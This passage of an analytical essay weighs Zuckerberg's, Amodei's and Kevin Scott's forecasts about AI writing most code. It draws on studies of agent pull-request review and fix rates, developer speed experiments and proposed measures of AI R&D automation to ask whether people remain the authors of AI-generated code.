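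Zuckerberg's other forecast that week is easier to test. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that his guess was that AI would be writing most of the code for Meta's AI efforts in 12 to 18 months, which means more than half by the end of October 2026 at the latest.

Meta's managers were aiming for something similar in their targets for 2026. In one group, they wanted 65% of engineers to use AI for more than 75% of the code they committed. If everyone commits the same amount of code and the other 35% of engineers don't use AI at all, the group could meet this target with AI contributing to only 49% of its code. If the others used AI for half of their code, the figure would be 66%. These percentages can also include code that engineers typed themselves with AI's help.

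A target is also weak evidence that people have already changed what they do, because managers set targets to bring about that change. Even a result for that group wouldn't settle either forecast unless the group worked on Llama. The forecast about code may well have come true, given what Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reporting by the middle of 2026, but that is an inference from other companies' reports. The forecast about development can't be scored without deciding what would count as half of development.

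### Interests and horizons

All three men had a commercial interest in promoting AI. Anthropic had released Claude Code as a research preview weeks before Amodei spoke, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that the company has since applied to list its shares on Nasdaq, where investors will care how useful its models are. Microsoft sells Copilot. Meta had less to gain directly from selling a coding tool because it released its Llama models as open source, but Zuckerberg was speaking at an event meant to persuade developers to build on them.

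All these interests favor predicting a high share and an early date, which is a reason to discount all three forecasts. But they don't explain why Amodei's date was so much earlier than Scott's. A more likely explanation is that Amodei was looking at a small company full of people who build AI and are keen to use it, while Scott was addressing code in general. Amodei's forecast was most accurate where those people work and least accurate for the industry as a whole.

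Redwood Research concluded more narrowly that Amodei's offhand remarks about Anthropic's code deserve little trust unless a more official and precise statement backs them up. The later figures support this. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Amodei, Cherny and the spokesperson gave figures for Anthropic ranging from 70% to nearly 100%. The most useful figure came from a document that specified that it counted merged lines and explained what the count left out.

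Scott's forecast is as vague as Amodei's about whose code it covers, but its longer horizon makes it much less sensitive to timing errors. An eight-month delay was longer than Amodei's entire first horizon, but it would be 13% of Scott's and would move his date from March to November 2030. The longer horizon also gives banks, hospitals and government departments time to adopt tools that Anthropic's engineers were using on the day they came out.

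## Whether people remain the authors of AI-generated code

Scott's 95% forecast is about who writes the lines of code. He also claims that the more important part of the work will stay entirely with people. That claim needs different evidence, because two engineers can contribute very different amounts to programs whose code is 100% AI-written. One might design the program and check the agent's code against cases she worked out herself, while the other asks for a program and merges whatever comes back.

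### Scott's argument from abstraction

Scott defends his claim about authorship by comparing AI with older programming tools. In the translation by Roger's Note, he says that AI just raises the level of abstraction, meaning that programmers can ignore more of the detail underneath. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Programmers already use tools that generate code for them, such as Xcode with its boilerplate.
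2. These tools change how programmers tell the machine what to do, but programmers still choose the problem and the design.
3. The best programmers can still look underneath when something goes wrong, as far down as machine code, the instructions that a processor runs.
4. AI is another tool of this kind, so all of this will stay true when AI generates most of the code.

Scott doesn't spell out the part about choosing the problem and the design, but the argument needs it.

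The compiler, an older example, would have supported Scott's point better than Xcode. Early programmers wrote in assembly language, whose instructions are close to the machine's own. Most later moved to high-level languages such as C++, which compilers translate into machine code. Counted in machine instructions instead of lines, the share of code generated by compilers would have passed 95% decades ago, yet nobody thinks compilers took over software engineering. This is a good reason not to infer from a 95% share that AI is doing the engineering. Whether people will keep doing it is a separate question that depends on how much AI is like a compiler.

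### How a prompt differs from a program

A compiler makes decisions too, such as where in the processor to keep a number, but the rules of the language prevent those decisions from changing what the program does. A prompt leaves the model to make decisions that do change it. Suppose an engineer asks for a function that removes duplicate customers from a list. The model might treat any two records with the same email address as one customer, or it might also require the names to match. The first rule would merge a couple who share an email address into one customer, and the second would keep them as two. Both versions fit the request, and the same model might write either on different days. If the engineer never thinks about shared email addresses, the model has made a design decision for her.

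She could rule this out with a more detailed prompt. But the more decisions she spells out, the closer her prompt gets to being a program, and the less work the model saves her. Older tools also make some decisions for programmers, such as the password rules in a ready-made login page. But those rules are the same every time, and thousands of other users have had a chance to find mistakes in them, whereas no one has used newly generated code yet.

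Generated code therefore needs checking, which compiled code rarely does, and this weakens Scott's point about looking underneath. Generated code is easier to read than machine code because it is in an ordinary programming language. But the industry needs only a few experts who can read machine code because compilers are so rarely wrong. If models make mistakes more often, someone has to check their output routinely, and it isn't enough that the best programmers are able to.

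Tests and review can supply that check. A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected answer. An engineer who writes good tests needn't care which program the model wrote, and she still defines what counts as correct. I think this is the best reply on Scott's behalf, but it works less well when the agent writes the tests too. Suppose a shop wants to give a discount on orders over $100, and an agent takes this to include orders of exactly $100. The agent will probably make the same mistake in its test, so the test will pass. Someone who knows the rule still has to read the code or the test.

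### How much would have to stay human

Elsewhere in the interview, Scott makes AI sound much less like a compiler. He expects agents to progress from five-second tasks to five-minute tasks, and then to complex work that they finish independently. He compares this to delegating work to colleagues without supervising every detail. A colleague who builds a feature independently is normally its author, or at least a co-author. So the comparison with older tools suits an engineer who gives a model small, exact instructions, but it is much less apt for the delegation Scott hopes for.

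Scott also agrees with Stebbings that Bolt and Lovable, tools that build websites from prompts, make everyone a programmer, because you no longer need to find someone to make your website. But people who hired a web developer decided what the site was for, and the developer did the engineering. If a tool replaces the developer, the tool does that engineering. Scott answers that the world's hardest computing problems will still need computer scientists. That is plausible, but it may make his claim impossible to refute, because "the more important part" could come to mean whatever AI can't do yet.

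Amodei's list of the tasks left to programmers is a fairer test because it names specific tasks, such as specifying the app and making its code work with other people's. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he said AI would make people more productive as long as some such tasks remained, but that "eventually all those little islands will get picked off by AI systems".

Amodei and Scott disagree, although "eventually" has no date and so doesn't by itself contradict a forecast for 2030. Amodei expected that within two to four years of his talk, models would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners and able to do anything a person can do on a computer. Four years from the talk is March 2029, a year before Scott's deadline.

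The evidence so far favors Scott on one very demanding kind of design work, inventing ways to train AI models. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that the agents had never seen. In the human researchers' method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and their best result reached 15% of the human method's gain. This is weaker evidence about ordinary software, where most designs resemble ones that models have seen many times.

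### Who checks agents' code

People often merge agents' work without a second person reviewing it. Amplifying sampled 268 merged agent pull requests from between 30 July and 28 August 2026, using only public repositories that belonged to an organisation or had been starred by at least ten GitHub users. Someone other than the author had reviewed 44% of the pull requests. The other 56% had no such reviewer, although Amplifying's summary is that "most" merged agent work still passes a human. If the sample was random, the margin of error is about six percentage points, so the true share with a reviewer could be as high as half.

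Someone may still have read the other 56%. An engineer who prompts an agent, reads its code and merges it under her own name counts as the author, not as a reviewer. Almost all of the Copilot agent's merged work had a human reviewer, while most of the work from OpenAI's Codex and from Cognition's agent, Devin, did not. The way reviewers are counted may explain part of this difference, because Codex saves its commits under the developer's own login. The explanation fits Devin less well, because Devin has its own bot account. Devin's unreviewed pull requests took a median of 20 minutes to merge, compared with 1.8 hours for the reviewed ones, and 20 minutes leaves little time to read a large change.

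Tests don't fully make up for the missing reviewers. Only 47.5% of Claude Code's merged pull requests changed a test file, compared with 69.2% of Codex's. Existing tests may cover some of the code in the others.

In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) studied what happens after pull requests are merged. They collected 6,774 merged pull requests from five coding agents and 5,044 from people, all in GitHub projects with at least 500 stars. For each one, they looked for a later pull request that fixed something, was merged within 30 days and changed at least one of the same files, ignoring files that change in nearly every pull request.

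Two changes to the same file may be unrelated, so two of the researchers went through 50 pairs of changes by hand and separated real fixes from the rest. A language model then judged the remaining pairs. One of the researchers checked samples of its judgments and found that 90% of the fixes the model had identified were real.

| | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests compared | 2,012 | 4,063 |
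| Share with a verified fix | 3.68% | 2.34% |
| Fixes opened by the same agent | 69.6% | n/a |
| Fixes opened by a person | 27.4% | 89.1% |
| Fixes opened by another agent or a bot | 3.0% | 10.9% |

The top two rows cover only the period for which the researchers had data on both groups. The rest cover every verified fix they found, 263 for agents and 110 for people.

Within the same repositories, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for humans', with a 95% confidence interval from 1.10 to 2.39. So agents' work probably needed more fixing, though the difference could be slight. The human group may contain unmarked AI-generated code, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

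Both rates are low, but the number of fixes also depends on the volume of code. Suppose a team used to merge 1,000 human-written pull requests a year, and agents now produce 5,000. At the study's rates, the number that need fixing would rise from about 23 to 184. People would open about 50 of those fixes, compared with 21 before, even though agents would fix most of their own mistakes.

Scott probably wouldn't count the agents' repairs against his claim, because he wants AI to do this kind of work. He said in the interview that Microsoft Research had started a large project to use AI to eliminate technical debt, the shortcuts that teams take to ship on time and have to fix later. Who noticed each fault matters more to his claim, and the study didn't measure that. If an engineer works out what is behind a user's complaint and tells the agent to repair it, the engineer has done the harder part,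 even though the agent opens the fix.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also cite a study by Sawada and others, who followed 508 agent-generated files and found that people made 83.2% of the commits. Both results can be right because one covers quick fixes and the other covers all changes to a file.

The fix study has very little evidence about Claude Code, which accounted for nearly all the agent-marked pull requests in Amplifying's sample by late November 2026. The study's data end in July 2025, and only 130 of its agent pull requests came from Claude Code.

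The agents' terms of service consistently make the human user legally responsible for the code, according to research by Treude that the fix study cites. The study also cites Seo and others, who found that developers feel less ownership of code as agents become more autonomous. Scott meant much more by authorship than legal responsibility, which a contract can assign to someone who has never read the code.

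### Whether the work has become faster

The best-known experiment on speed is now out of date. In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had 16 experienced developers do 246 tasks, some with AI and some without. They took 19% longer with AI. METR tried again with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that AI was probably speeding developers up. It couldn't reliably estimate the speedup, partly because developers were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

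Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has more recent evidence from inside a company. Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though individual steps in the process could still have become much faster. It also found that AI was automating some components of the work, "but humans remain involved".

Six months earlier, Google had said that AI was generating 75% of its new code. Both findings can be true if writing code is a small part of research. If a project takes 100 days, 20 of them spent writing code, and AI cuts those 20 days to two, the project takes 82 days. It takes 92 if checking the generated code adds another ten.

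The lack of acceleration doesn't prove that people are doing the important part, because much of the remaining time could be spent waiting for experiments to run. Google also has an incentive to report both a high share of AI-generated code and little acceleration. A high share helps it sell its models, while the finding about acceleration comes from an assessment of the risks of AI research, where it is more reassuring if AI isn't speeding up the work.

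### What would show who does the engineering

Fraga (2026), in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*, reported in October that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, thinks the percentage of AI-written code is no longer relevant at Google, which now tracks productivity and quality. That is sensible for managing engineers, since a team can reach 95% whether or not it designs its software carefully. But if Google stops publishing the percentage, outsiders will be worse off, because productivity and quality are even harder for them to check.

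In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose other measures for AI research. One is the share of spending that goes to capital, such as computers, rather than people. Suppose a company spends $80 million a year on engineers and $20 million on computing. If agents took over the engineering, money would probably move from salaries to computing. If AI's share of the code rose from 20% to 95% and the split in spending didn't change, agents would probably have replaced a lot of typing but few engineers. The measure is imperfect because spending on computing also rises when a company trains a bigger model. Chan and colleagues also want to track whether people's ability to oversee the research keeps up with its speed.

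Team size could be another sign. Scott guessed that small teams would take on larger projects, and said that ten really good, highly motivated engineers with powerful tools could get a great deal done. Small teams are easier to coordinate, since ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk to each other, while fifty form 1,225.

But if ten engineers do the work of fifty, each is responsible for five times as much software. They can spend more of their time checking it, rely on AI to check it, or check less of it. A team that copes by merging code nobody has read would fit Scott's guess about small teams but contradict his claim about authorship.
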